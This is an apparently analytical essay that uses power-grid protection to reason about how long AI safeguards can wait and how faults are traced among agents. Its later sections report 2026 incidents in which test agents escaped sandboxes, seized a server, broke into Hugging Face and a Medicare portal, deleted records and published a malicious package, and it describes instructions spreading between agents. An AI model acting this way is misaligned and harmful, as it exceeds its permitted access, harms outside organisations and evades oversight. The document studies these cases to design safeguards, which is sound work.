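Reclosing works because many faults on overhead lines last only while the line supplies them with current. For example, lightning may start an arc across an insulator, and current from the line then sustains it. Once the breaker opens, the arc goes out and the air insulates again.

Estimates of the share of transient faults vary. ABB's *Auto-reclosing* states that about 80% to 85% of faults on medium-voltage overhead lines are arcs that a brief disconnection can clear. In *Discovering and Diagnosing Protection Anomalies on Distribution Systems*, Wischkaemper, Benner and colleagues (2023) cite studies in which three reclosing attempts cleared as many as 90% of faults. They warn that even the most recent of these studies are decades old and may no longer be valid.

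Meisinger (2017), in *Combining Fault Mitigation Strategies Substantially Improves Overhead Medium-Voltage Feeder Reliability*, assumes much lower shares of transient faults, with 50% on the branches of a distribution feeder and 20% on its main line. The paper calls the 50% figure extremely conservative. Records may also understate the true share. If a transient fault melts a fuse, the customers behind the fuse have no power until a crew arrives, and the utility usually records the fault as lasting.

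Cables are different because an arc that burns through their solid insulation damages it permanently. *Survey on Methods for Detection, Classification and Location of Faults* (2025) treats every fault in an insulated cable as permanent by default. Engineers do not normally use reclosing on cables because it would only send fault current through the damaged cable again.

Many feeders combine both types of line. ABB's *Distribution Automation Handbook* presents a year of fault data from 59 Finnish utilities, in which reclosing was less effective where the proportion of cable was higher. A second or third attempt still cleared some faults, but far fewer than the attempt before it.

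### Fuse saving

On many distribution feeders, a fuse protects each branch line. Fuses are cheap and selective, but each works only once, so even a twig briefly touching the line can leave the branch without power until a crew replaces the fuse.

Fuse saving avoids this by temporarily reversing the order of time grading. A recloser, a breaker that recloses automatically, sits on the main line and trips before the fuse can melt. Everyone beyond the recloser, including customers on healthy branches, briefly loses power. If the fault is still there after one or two attempts, the recloser switches to a slower curve, so the fuse melts first and disconnects only its own branch.

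The method works only within a range of fault currents. Above that range, the fuse melts before the recloser can interrupt the current, so customers on the healthy branches lose power briefly and the crew still has to replace the fuse.

Meisinger's example shows how many customers this affects. A feeder has six branches with 100 customers each, and each branch has one transient and one lasting fault a year. Fuse saving succeeds for half the transient faults. In the table, each time a customer loses power counts as one interruption.

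| Arrangement | Long interruptions per year | Brief interruptions per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fuses clear every fault | 1,200 | 0 |
| Fuse saving | 900 | 6,300 |
| A small recloser on each branch instead of a fuse | 600 | 600 |

Fuse saving therefore causes 21 brief interruptions for each long one it prevents. If a long interruption lasts one hour and a brief one five seconds, fuse saving still prevents 300 customer-hours of interruption and adds about nine. That is worthwhile for homes, but less so for a factory whose process stops whenever the power dips. Small reclosers on the branches result in fewer interruptions of both kinds because they limit the brief ones to the faulted branch too. Meisinger works for S&C Electric, which makes such devices.

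Another way to isolate a branch is to count the interruptions. Electricity North West, in north-west England, prefers reclosers that make two fast trips followed by two slower ones (*Policy for Automatic Reclosing of 33/11/6.6kV Overhead Lines*, 2023). On some branches the company fits links that detect pulses of fault current. After two pulses, a link opens during the dead time, when no current is flowing, so it never has to interrupt a fault current. The recloser then restores the rest of the feeder.

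### Giving up selectivity to protect people and prevent fires

A worker who drops a tool near live equipment can cause a short circuit, and the resulting arc can burn them within a fraction of a second. Engineers therefore often add a maintenance setting to the upstream relay. The worker switches the setting on before starting, and the relay then trips at a low threshold without deliberate delay.

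In the four-relay line described earlier, relay 1 had a definite-time delay of 1.8 seconds and its breaker took another 0.1 seconds to interrupt the current, so a 6,000 A fault lasted 1.9 seconds. If the maintenance setting lets the relay respond in 0.05 seconds, the fault lasts 0.15 seconds and releases about 8% as much energy. But if the threshold is 1,000 A, a 1,200 A fault beyond relay 4 will also trip relay 1 and disconnect the whole line. Engineers accept this because the work lasts only a few hours and an outage does far less harm than a serious burn. If the worker forgets to switch the setting off afterwards, the line will stay unselective.

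Some utilities make a similar choice for whole districts when wildfire risk is high. According to Wischkaemper and colleagues, they switch reclosers to fast, sensitive settings in hot, dry and windy periods. The reclosers then trip without deliberate delay and do not reclose, because reclosing could cause another burst of fault current and start a fire. Some utilities credit these settings with fewer ignitions.

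Restoring power takes much longer under these settings because a crew may have to inspect the entire disconnected section first, which can take hours. Wischkaemper and colleagues describe a failing cable fitting that produced 79 short pulses of current over six and a half months. Each pulse stopped by itself, and all but three interrupted no customers. Those three occurred while the fast settings were on, and each time the recloser disconnected 1,900 customers. In one recording, the pulse had ended two cycles before the recloser opened, so the crew had nothing to find.

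In the 1990s, the industry advised waiting tens of seconds before tripping for a weak fault such as a fallen conductor, even when the fault was certain, so that a small fuse had time to clear it first. The fast settings reverse that preference because the harm from a fire now outweighs the harm from a wide outage.

### Shedding load without locating the cause

Under-frequency load shedding disconnects customers whose circuits have no fault. All the generators in a synchronised network share one frequency. If a large power station trips, the remaining generators have to supply more power than their turbines provide, so they slow down and the frequency falls everywhere. If it falls too far, more generators trip to avoid damage, and the network can collapse.

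Relays at many substations measure the frequency, and each disconnects a preset block of customers when the frequency falls below a threshold. Suppose demand is 30,000 megawatts and generation falls 2,000 megawatts short. A first block of 5% removes 1,500 megawatts of demand, so the frequency falls more slowly. If the frequency still reaches the next threshold, a second block disconnects, and supply then exceeds demand. The thresholds match the amount of demand disconnected to the size of the shortage, without any relay identifying the power station that failed.

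On 9 August 2019, Britain's network lost an offshore wind farm, a gas-fired power station and many small generators almost simultaneously after a lightning strike. The frequency fell from its normal 50 hertz to 48.8, and protective relays disconnected about a million customers. Operators brought other generation into service and restored those customers within about 45 minutes. Rail delays lasted much longer because some trains had shut down at the low frequency and needed a technician to restart them.

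A signal shared by the whole network, such as frequency, cannot reveal a local problem. In Ohio in August 2003, lines were overloaded while the frequency was still close to normal, so under-frequency relays could not have disconnected the load around Cleveland and Akron in time to prevent the collapse.

### Confirming a wide trip first

Busbar protection opens the breaker of every line connected to the faulty busbar, and reclosing cannot readily correct a mistaken trip. Faults on substation equipment are less likely than arcs on overhead lines to clear by themselves, and closing a breaker onto such a fault sends a very heavy current through the substation. Electricity North West blocks automatic reclosing on its 33,000 V lines after busbar protection operates.

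Faulty switch contacts are another reason to require two measurements to agree before a busbar trips. In a large substation with several busbars, switches determine which busbar each line is connected to, and the differential relay for each busbar needs their positions to add up the right currents. Suppose 600 A enters a busbar on one line and leaves on two others, 400 A on one and 200 A on the other. If a faulty switch contact makes the relay leave out the 200 A line, it calculates a false differential current of 200 A.

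A second measurement, called the check zone, adds up the currents of all the lines at the substation, regardless of the switch positions. In this example the total is zero, so the busbar does not trip. The check zone cannot determine which busbar has a fault, so it is used together with the first measurement, to rule out errors caused by a wrong switch position.

The two measurements need to be independent. If they share a current transformer and its wiring breaks, both will show a false difference. Designers can give the check zone its own current transformers or also require a drop in busbar voltage before tripping, since a broken measuring wire does not lower that voltage.

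### Mitigation before diagnosis in software

Operators of large online services also try to limit the damage before they know its cause. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, a collaboration between Google and the publisher O'Reilly, recommends preparing measures that work for many kinds of outage and do not require a full understanding of the problem. Examples include:

- rollback, which returns the software or its data to an earlier version that worked;
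- draining, which moves users' requests from a failing location to a healthy one;
- quarantine, which isolates part of the workload, such as one user's requests, so that it stops disrupting the rest.

If engineers roll back before investigating, users can get a working service again without waiting for the engineers to find and fix the cause. Mace considers it much easier to build broad mitigations than to speed up diagnosis.

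Some diagnosis is still necessary. In Mace's example, a new release causes errors in one location, and the operators move that location's traffic elsewhere. Half an hour later the next location receives the same release, and the errors return. The operators need to know that the release caused the errors so that they can roll it back, but they don't need to find the bug first.

A mitigation can also make an outage worse. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) describes a 15-minute global outage of YouTube in 2016. Google's engineers tried to relieve the servers with a risky load-shedding procedure, which instead caused a cascading failure. Walcer and colleagues advise operators to take only as much risk in a mitigation as the outage's severity justifies, and to test recovery procedures before an emergency.

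They also recommend automating a mitigation when there is a clear signal that a particular failure is occurring, and looking for the root cause after users have recovered. Their example is a March 2023 outage in which several networking devices failed almost simultaneously. It lasted six days and affected an estimated 70% of services to some degree.

### When the approach is sound

Disconnecting too much is reasonable only if the interruption is brief and does little harm. How brief it must be depends on the customer. Electricity North West expects homes and shops to cope with 15 to 20 seconds without power, and uses a standard dead time of 5 seconds. Industrial customers may need power back in less than a second, so that their motors can coast through the interruption.

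Restoration also has to be safe. A motor that is still spinning generates its own voltage, which can be out of step with the network when the breaker recloses. In one of ABB's examples, this voltage takes about half a second to decay to a safe level, so a shorter dead time could damage the motor. Small generators on the feeder have to disconnect during the dead time for the same reason. After a conductor falls, reclosing could electrocute someone, so protection that detects such faults normally does not start reclosing.

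Finally, the restart should test whether the fault persists. Reclosing the breaker on a power line usually does this, because a lasting short circuit immediately draws a heavy current. The failing cable fitting would have passed this test, since it worked normally between pulses. Similarly, an AI agent that misbehaved only occasionally could pass a restart, even if stopping and restarting it were easy.

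The test needs a limit on the number of attempts. A recloser normally locks itself open after a set number, but Wischkaemper and colleagues found twelve cases in which a recloser operated dozens of times or more. One operated 1,100 times, and another tripped and reclosed about 320 times in 22 minutes. The utility had not known about most of these cases.

Even a few attempts to restore power can disturb healthy feeders. Each attempt lowers the voltage at the substation. As the voltage recovers, motors on other feeders draw extra current, which can trip those feeders' breakers. Meisinger attributes 80% of one utility's unexplained substation breaker trips to this effect.

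A gentler test is to close the breaker's contacts for only a quarter to half of a cycle and examine the resulting current pulse. According to Meisinger, two such pulses release about 5% as much energy as repeatedly reclosing onto a fault. *Event Analysis of Pulse-reclosers in Distribution Systems Through Sparse Representation* (2017) includes a field recording of this test during a permanent fault between one conductor and earth. The device detected the fault from the pulse and stayed open on all three conductors.

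## How long can an AI safeguard wait?

An outer safeguard can delay a stop to give one nearer the fault time to act first (delay for precedence). A safeguard can also delay a stop to find out whether anything is wrong (delay for evidence).

Time grading uses delay only for precedence, to let another relay act first. In the small network, relay 2 detects a fault on section 3 at once, and waiting gives it no further evidence of the fault. The engineer can calculate this delay from the grading margin, but can't calculate a delay for evidence, because it lasts until someone has seen enough to decide.

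When a person reviews an alert, the delay is mostly for gathering evidence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped from isolated environments in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool had flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff correctly traced the activity to a cybersecurity test whose agents were leaving one another messages on an internal server. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before, and they kept using it until the server failed on 4 July.

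OpenAI has since put a time limit on such reviews. CyberScoop reports that staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes if monitoring detects a problem, and that the work will pause automatically if the problem is not resolved. This adds delay for precedence to the review, because the human reviewer (the inner safeguard) can act first and the automatic pause (the outer safeguard) acts if the reviewer does not.

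### Nested timeouts

Programmers already use delay to set precedence when they choose timeouts. A timeout limits how long a program waits for a reply. If one program calls a second, which calls a third, the timeout on the call to the third has to expire first.

Suppose a coordinating agent asks a research agent for a report, and the research agent queries a database. The limits are 10 seconds for the query, 15 seconds for the research agent's task and 20 seconds for the whole job. If the database stops responding, the sequence is:

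1. At 10 s, the query times out and the research agent receives an error.
2. By 15 s, the research agent replies that one figure is missing.
3. By 20 s, the coordinating agent finishes the job without that figure.

Only the query fails. If a programmer had swapped the first and last limits, the whole job would end at 10 seconds and lose all the agents' work. The query could also run for another 10 seconds with no program waiting for the result. If the query were a payment, it could go through after the user had seen an error message.

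Retries use up the margins. If the research agent repeats the failed query once, after a pause of one second, it needs 10 + 1 + 10 = 21 seconds. Both outer limits then expire during the second attempt. To keep the margin, each outer limit has to be:

T_outer = n × T_inner + (n − 1) × p + m

Here n is the number of attempts, p is the pause between them and m is the margin. The table uses p = 1 second and m = 5 seconds, and assumes that the coordinating agent also retries the research agent's task.

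| Attempts at each level | Query limit | Task limit | Job limit | Most queries sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 s | 15 s | 20 s | 1 |
| 2 | 10 s | 26 s | 58 s | 4 |
| 3 | 10 s | 37 s | 118 s | 9 |

Each extra definite-time relay in series adds one margin to the delay at the source, but retries multiply the delay at every level. They also send up to nine queries to a database that is already failing. The programmer can keep the original limits by shortening each attempt. For example, two attempts of 4.5 seconds with a one-second pause between them fit into 10 seconds, but a query that would have succeeded after 6 seconds would then fail both times.

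A timeout only detects a missing reply, so it will not stop an agent that promptly deletes the wrong file. To grade stops for harmful behaviour, a designer would need an alarm that clears once the inner stop has worked, as the fault current disappears when breaker 3 opens. Otherwise the outer stop would act every time. The alarm may not clear among AI agents. *INFA-Guard* (2026), which proposes a defence for multi-agent systems, illustrates a case in which finding and repairing the attacking agents does not prevent the system from collapsing, because other agents are already infected.

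### How fast do bad instructions spread among agents?

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measures an attack that spreads through items agents share with one another. Each of the four language models had three runs, with 30 agents per run.

| Model | Agents reached by the end | Longest chain of transmission |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% | 7–8 hops |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% | 5–7 hops |
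| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% | 3–8 hops |

The attack reached about one new agent every two time steps, or every two to three steps with Luna. By step 20 it had reached 28% of the Luna agents and 36% to 43% of the others. The number of agents reached grew roughly linearly, which is consistent with the spread being limited by how often agents exchange items rather than by how easily each one is compromised.

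With linear growth, the attack reaches about five more agents for every ten steps of delay. However, a simulation step has no fixed length in real time. If a step took a minute, the attack could reach 15 more agents, half the population, in the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for alerting staff. If a step took an hour, it would usually reach no more agents in that time.

*Mind Viruses* (2026) examines whether a self-propagating idea can spread exponentially among agents, which requires the idea to stay contagious from one hop to the next. The experiment plants the idea in a file belonging to one agent, which then interacts with fresh agents in parallel sessions. The agents it infects meet more fresh agents, and so on. After each session, a language model judges whether the new agent's files contain the idea and directives likely to make the agent pass it on.

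How long a safeguard can wait depends partly on how likely each contact is to spread the infection. Suppose each infected agent meets five uninfected ones per generation. If the chance of infection is 40%, each agent infects two others on average, so one infected agent leads to 32 new cases in the fifth generation, more than in all the earlier generations combined. If the chance is 10%, each agent infects 0.5 others on average, and the spread dies out even if no safeguard acts.

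A designer setting a delay would need to know how many agents carry a fault after each step. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) records this for a single planted error in teams of agents, with 60 runs for each combination of software framework, task and attack.

Different organisations may also own different agents and safeguards. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an error can spread from one organisation's agents into another's network, and that the second organisation cannot see or control the error's path. The second organisation would struggle to confirm that the first one's safeguards will act before its own. Power engineers face a similar problem when another company owns the next relay.

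### How long did the incidents of 2026 last?

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered real organisations' systems. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth case.

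Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs another OpenAI case from documents presented to the Australian parliament. An agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

The table gives the times for all of these cases. All dates are in 2026, and detection means detection by the agent's developer.

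| Incident | Onset | Detection | Stop | Scope of the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over an internal server | 26 June | 27 June, and again on 5 July | 5 July | The server and the agents' credentials |
| OpenAI agents reach the internet and break into Hugging Face | 8 July; break-in 11–13 July | 19 July | From 19 July | Active runs of one test at first |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Not given | Not given |
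| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | Not given | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company in four runs | April or later; exact date not given | 24 July | Not given | Not given |
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious software package | April or later; exact date not given | 24 July | Package removed within about an hour; run later timed out | One package, then one run |
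| Claude research model enters outside accounts | April or later; exact date not given | 24 July | Model ended its own attack | One run |

Detection and decision-making took far longer than any grading margin. OpenAI took 11 days to detect the activity that began on 8 July, and up to 54 days to record the Medicare breach. It then took another 29 days to email the Australian agency responsible, whose staff found the message a day and a half later.

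In two of the cases, outsiders responded before the developer did, acting as back-up protection because the primary protection had failed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that the company had detected and responded to the intrusion, three days before OpenAI's alert. In the other case, a public registry automatically removed the package that Claude Mythos 5 had published there, and Anthropic discovered the case only when it reviewed old records.

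The scope of the stops also varied. On 5 July OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, which closed one route to the internet but did not change the agents' behaviour. It resumed the tests two days later, and by 8 July agents had found another route. Anthropic stopped all of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review and a day before it identified the three incidents.

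The table covers only cases with enough published detail. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. Unnamed employees acknowledged that they had known for weeks. In October OpenAI disclosed four more cases. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) reports that the company rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

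### Which harms leave room for delay?

A delay is safe if the stop still comes before the harm becomes irreversible:

t_detect + t_wait + t_stop < t_irreversible

The pace of the agents' actions gives a rough idea of how long t_wait can be. Fortune (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face consisted of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed. That is an average of two to three per minute. A graded 10-second delay would allow less than one extra action on average, while a 30-minute delay would allow 70 to 90.

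A harm that requires many actions leaves time for a short graded delay. Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the agents gained administrator access across several Hugging Face clusters in under 13 hours. That gives a human security team little time to respond, but it is still thousands of times longer than a 10-second delay. When a single action is enough to cause the harm, there is no time for a delay once that action has started.

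The table applies this reasoning to different harms. The time limits are judgements, not measurements.

| Harm | Can someone undo it? | Acceptable delay after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure in an internal draft | Yes, cheaply | Hours, enough for human review |
| Step-by-step intrusion | Partly; new passwords help, but copied data stays copied | Seconds to a few minutes |
| Bad instructions copied between agents | Only by checking every agent that may have received them | Less than the usual time between exchanges |
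| Payment | Sometimes, if the bank or recipient cooperates | None once the money has left |
| Publication | Rarely, because others may already have a copy | None once it is public |
| Deletion | Only from a back-up copy | None |

In the Anthropic cases, Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked. Claude Mythos 5 published a package that was public for only about an hour, but 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it in that time. Mythos 5 also tried to get money for a phone number it needed to register an account, but failed.

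The Mythos 5 case also shows that the acceptable delay can change during a run. Within its first 70 actions, the model settled on a plan to publish the package, but it did not publish it until about action 1,400 of 1,881. Anthropic says the runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so if the model worked at an even pace, about 7 to 24 hours passed between planning and publication. A person would have had time to review an early alarm. After publication, even a half-hour review would have taken up much of the hour in which the 15 systems ran the package.

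Evidence can get worse while a safeguard waits for it. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run, paused it at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and near zero by the time of publication. A reviewer who waited to question the model would have received a more reassuring answer as the danger increased.

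Milder interventions also quickly became less effective. In another set of replays, Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were within the scope of the task. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had received, but in only 40% if it had taken three turns since the reminder.

For payments, publication and deletion, a designer can delay the action itself instead of delaying the safeguard that stops it. If a system holds every large payment for ten minutes while a person or a second program checks it, a wrong payment can be stopped before it leaves, and legitimate payments arrive ten minutes late. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) recommends checkpoints between the parts of an AI system, especially before decisions with irreversible consequences, but does not measure how well such checkpoints work.

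### Are most errors harmless enough to wait for?

Stopping agents at every alarm could do more damage than the errors themselves if most errors are slow and harmless. Anthropic's figures partly support this objection. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. A later search covered 481 million records, including many from outside cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude then looked more closely and found only the four known incidents, which comprised seven runs.

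If each of those flags had stopped an agent, there would have been about 1.3 million stops for every harmful run. The search was deliberately broad and covered past records, so a live alarm would be more selective. Still, the figures show that a weak signal cannot justify an immediate stop. They do not show how often agents' errors are harmless in general, because the reviews checked for only one kind of serious harm.

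How long to wait depends on the costs as well as the frequency. Stopping at once is better than waiting if:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the probability that the alarm is genuine, H is the extra harm that waiting would allow, and C is the harm a needless stop would cause. If one alarm in a hundred is genuine, H must be more than 99 times C to justify stopping. A wrong figure in a draft would rarely meet that condition, but deleting a customer database easily could, particularly if the stop is a brief pause that an operator can lift. The objection therefore justifies waiting when the alarm is weak or the harm is reversible, but not when the alarm is fairly reliable and the next action could be irreversible.

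An error can also look harmless at first. The message board behind the Hugging Face incident began on 12 May, when an agent that could not find a file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Stopping a test over such a note would have seemed excessive. By 26 May agents had used information from the board to reach the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team saw both the board and the forbidden access. There were then more than six weeks in which to gather evidence, but the leaders who handled the server failure in July did not know how significant the messages were, so no one decided to stop the agents before they entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

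## How accurately can a failure among AI agents be located?

Stopping only one agent, as a unit system trips only one section, requires knowing which agent is at fault. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying which agent, and which of its steps, caused a multi-agent system to fail.

### What counts as the cause

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task its usual definition. Agents take turns, one step at a time, until the run succeeds or fails. Take a failed run and replace one mistaken step with a correct one. Everything before that step stays the same, and everything after it adjusts. If the run now succeeds, the step was a decisive error:

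(i, t) is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0

Here τ is the original run and τ^(i,t) is the run after correcting what agent i did at step t. Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which a method names the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step.

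The definition treats only wrong answers as failures, so an agent that broke into a database and returned the right figure would count as a success. The results below therefore apply to harmful behaviour only by analogy.

A wrong answer usually becomes visible at the end of a run, often well after the mistake behind it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, trace a run of 15 steps in which three agents had to find the missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language:

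1. At step 8, the agent that browses the web returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators.
2. At step 9, the agent that assigns the work passed them on without checking.
3. At step 12, a third agent made up a solution based on them.
4. The system answered "k". The right answer was a backtick.

Wang and colleagues consider step 12 decisive, because correcting step 8 or step 9 would have reduced the error without removing it. A safeguard that stopped the first agent to make a mistake would have stopped the web browser, and one that checked only the final answer would have given no information about step 12.

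*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes two patterns in which the symptom appears at a different step from the original error. In a cascade, later agents reuse a wrong result, so their steps look wrong even if they did their own part properly. Similarly, heavy current flows through healthy sections of a line on its way to a fault. In a loop, agents keep repeating an attempt that makes no progress, and the last step only marks where the run reached its limit. Some visible mistakes also do no damage, because another agent corrects them later.

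### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs. In 126 of them, a program had assembled a team of agents for the task, and these runs lasted at most 10 steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and lasted up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the causes of failure, nearly half an hour per run.

The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, look for the mistake in each log using one of three methods. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it identified, or repeatedly halved the log, keeping the half it judged to contain the mistake. The table shows the results when the model was not given the correct answer to the task.

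| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, hand-crafted team | Step, hand-crafted team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

On the generated teams, all three methods found the right step less often than random guessing would. Averaged over both kinds of team, with and without the correct answer, the best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and a different method was best at identifying the step, with 14.2% accuracy.

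Step accuracy fell almost to zero on the longest logs. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that this happens because longer logs contain more irrelevant detail and make the original error harder to tell from its consequences.

Many wrong predictions were fairly close to the labelled step. Counting predictions within five steps as correct raises the whole-log method's step accuracy on the hand-crafted team from about 4% to 43%. A prediction that close would help a developer, but several agents may have acted within those steps. All three methods also correctly identified the web browser as the agent that caused the most failures across the hand-crafted team's runs. A developer could use this result to decide which agent to improve, but not to decide which agent to stop in a particular run.

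### What a fuller record adds

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a developer could not reliably find the cause of the failure from such logs in at least 21% of the cases. The paper's benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three systems, with each agent's inputs, instructions and tool results. It also includes the software needed to run the tasks again.

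The table gives average results with GPT-4o. In the first four rows with a full record, the model can open individual steps as it needs them.

| Evidence | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full record, correct answer known | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record, correct answer unknown | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Full record and re-runs, correct answer known | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Full record and re-runs, correct answer unknown | 60.6% | 27.6% |
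| Inputs hidden, correct answer known | 56% | 19% |
| Inputs and system description hidden, correct answer known | 54% | 17% |

Even with the full record and the correct answer, the method identifies the wrong agent in about one run in three. Hiding the inputs reduces step accuracy by more than a third. If an agent passes on a false figure, its output alone does not show whether it invented the figure or received it from another agent. What a system records when agents hand over work can therefore matter as much as the method used to analyze the record.

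Re-running helps less, adding 3 percentage points to step accuracy when the answer is known and less than 1 point to agent accuracy. The method selects up to three suspect steps, replays the run to each one, changes the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake, and checks whether the next three steps improve. Chen and colleagues stop after three steps because random variation would otherwise obscure the result. The method requires steps that can be repeated safely, which rules out real payments or deletions.

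In Magentic-One, the method found 52% of the decisive errors that occurred in the last third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 8% of those in the first. Yet most of this system's decisive errors occurred early, when the agent in charge planned the task and assigned the work. Early errors are also the most useful for a safeguard to find, because they leave the most time to act.

### Tracing how an error spreads

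Liao and colleagues achieved much higher accuracy on Who&When with a method called EMFA. It works in five steps:

1. Find the step at which the failure became visible.
2. Work out which steps used information from which earlier ones.
3. Trace that information back from the visible failure, and look separately for loops.
4. Select up to two suspect steps from each of these searches.
5. Ask a language model which suspect, if corrected, would have rescued the run.

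When it uses GPT-4o and isn't given the correct answer, EMFA reaches 74.1% agent accuracy and 32.8% step accuracy on the hand-crafted team, and 66.7% agent accuracy and 50.0% step accuracy on the generated teams. Step accuracy falls to 1.7% on the hand-crafted team without the tracing, and to 33.3% on the generated teams without the search for loops.

These figures come from few runs. A step accuracy of 32.8% means 19 correct answers out of 58, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 21% to 45%. EMFA leads the next-best method by two of those runs. Its rules for dividing responsibility, for example between the author of a plan and the agent that carries it out, may also suit this benchmark better than others.

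Newer models did not improve EMFA's results:

| Model | Agent, hand-crafted team | Step, hand-crafted team | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 72.4% | 29.3% | 56.4% | 39.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 67.2% | 25.9% | 53.6% | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.4% | 24.6% | 55.6% | 40.5% |

One possible reason is that Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o as their standard model, so their instructions may suit it best. Wang and colleagues tested other models with their own method, which also traces dependencies between steps but uses the correct answer. With it, GPT-5 found the right step in 47.6% of the generated runs and 24.1% of the hand-crafted ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 46.0% and 19.0%, respectively.

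When GPT-5 just read the whole log, it scored only 15.9% and 3.4%, about the same as GPT-4o. The search method therefore mattered more than the choice between these two models. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

Training a model specifically for attribution can also raise accuracy. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, report 81.0% for agents and 63.3% for steps on a benchmark called TracerTraj, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro without such training reaches 54.3% and 32.7%. But TracerTraj's labels were generated automatically, partly by planting faults in runs, and a model trained on planted faults may not recognise natural ones.

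Li, Bei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning*, found a large drop of this kind. They trained a small network that costs almost nothing to run, and scored it from 0 to 100, with penalties for missing faulty agents and for accusing the wrong ones. The network scored 74.2 on the benchmark that supplied its training data and 37.9 on Who&When. Gemini 2.5 Flash, without special training, scored 42.0 on the first benchmark and 55.6 on Who&When.

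### Do experts agree on the cause?

Accuracy scores mean little unless the labels they are measured against are reliable. Chen and colleagues measured agreement among their three annotators before they discussed the cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.72 for agent labels and 0.64 for step labels. In Who&When, individual annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Both teams then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, so the final labels look more certain than the first judgements were.

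The two benchmarks also define the cause differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it two steps later. Zhang and colleagues would blame the first agent, because correcting its step would have rescued the run. Chen and colleagues look for the step at which failure became inevitable. They would blame the checker, because the run could still have recovered until the check failed. A safeguard built on Chen and colleagues' definition could stop the checker and leave the agent that invents facts running.

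*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a failure often has several valid attributions. For example, one analyst may expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to solve the task with code. For the paper's benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure in each of 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

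In and colleagues conclude that models did poorly on earlier benchmarks because they had to give a single answer, not because the models were weak. They asked models for a ranked list of attributions and scored it from 0 to 1. A list scored higher if the steps that most experts had marked were near the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-crafted runs and 0.79 on automatically generated ones, while random lists scored 0.13 and 0.31. Combining different companies' models raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82.

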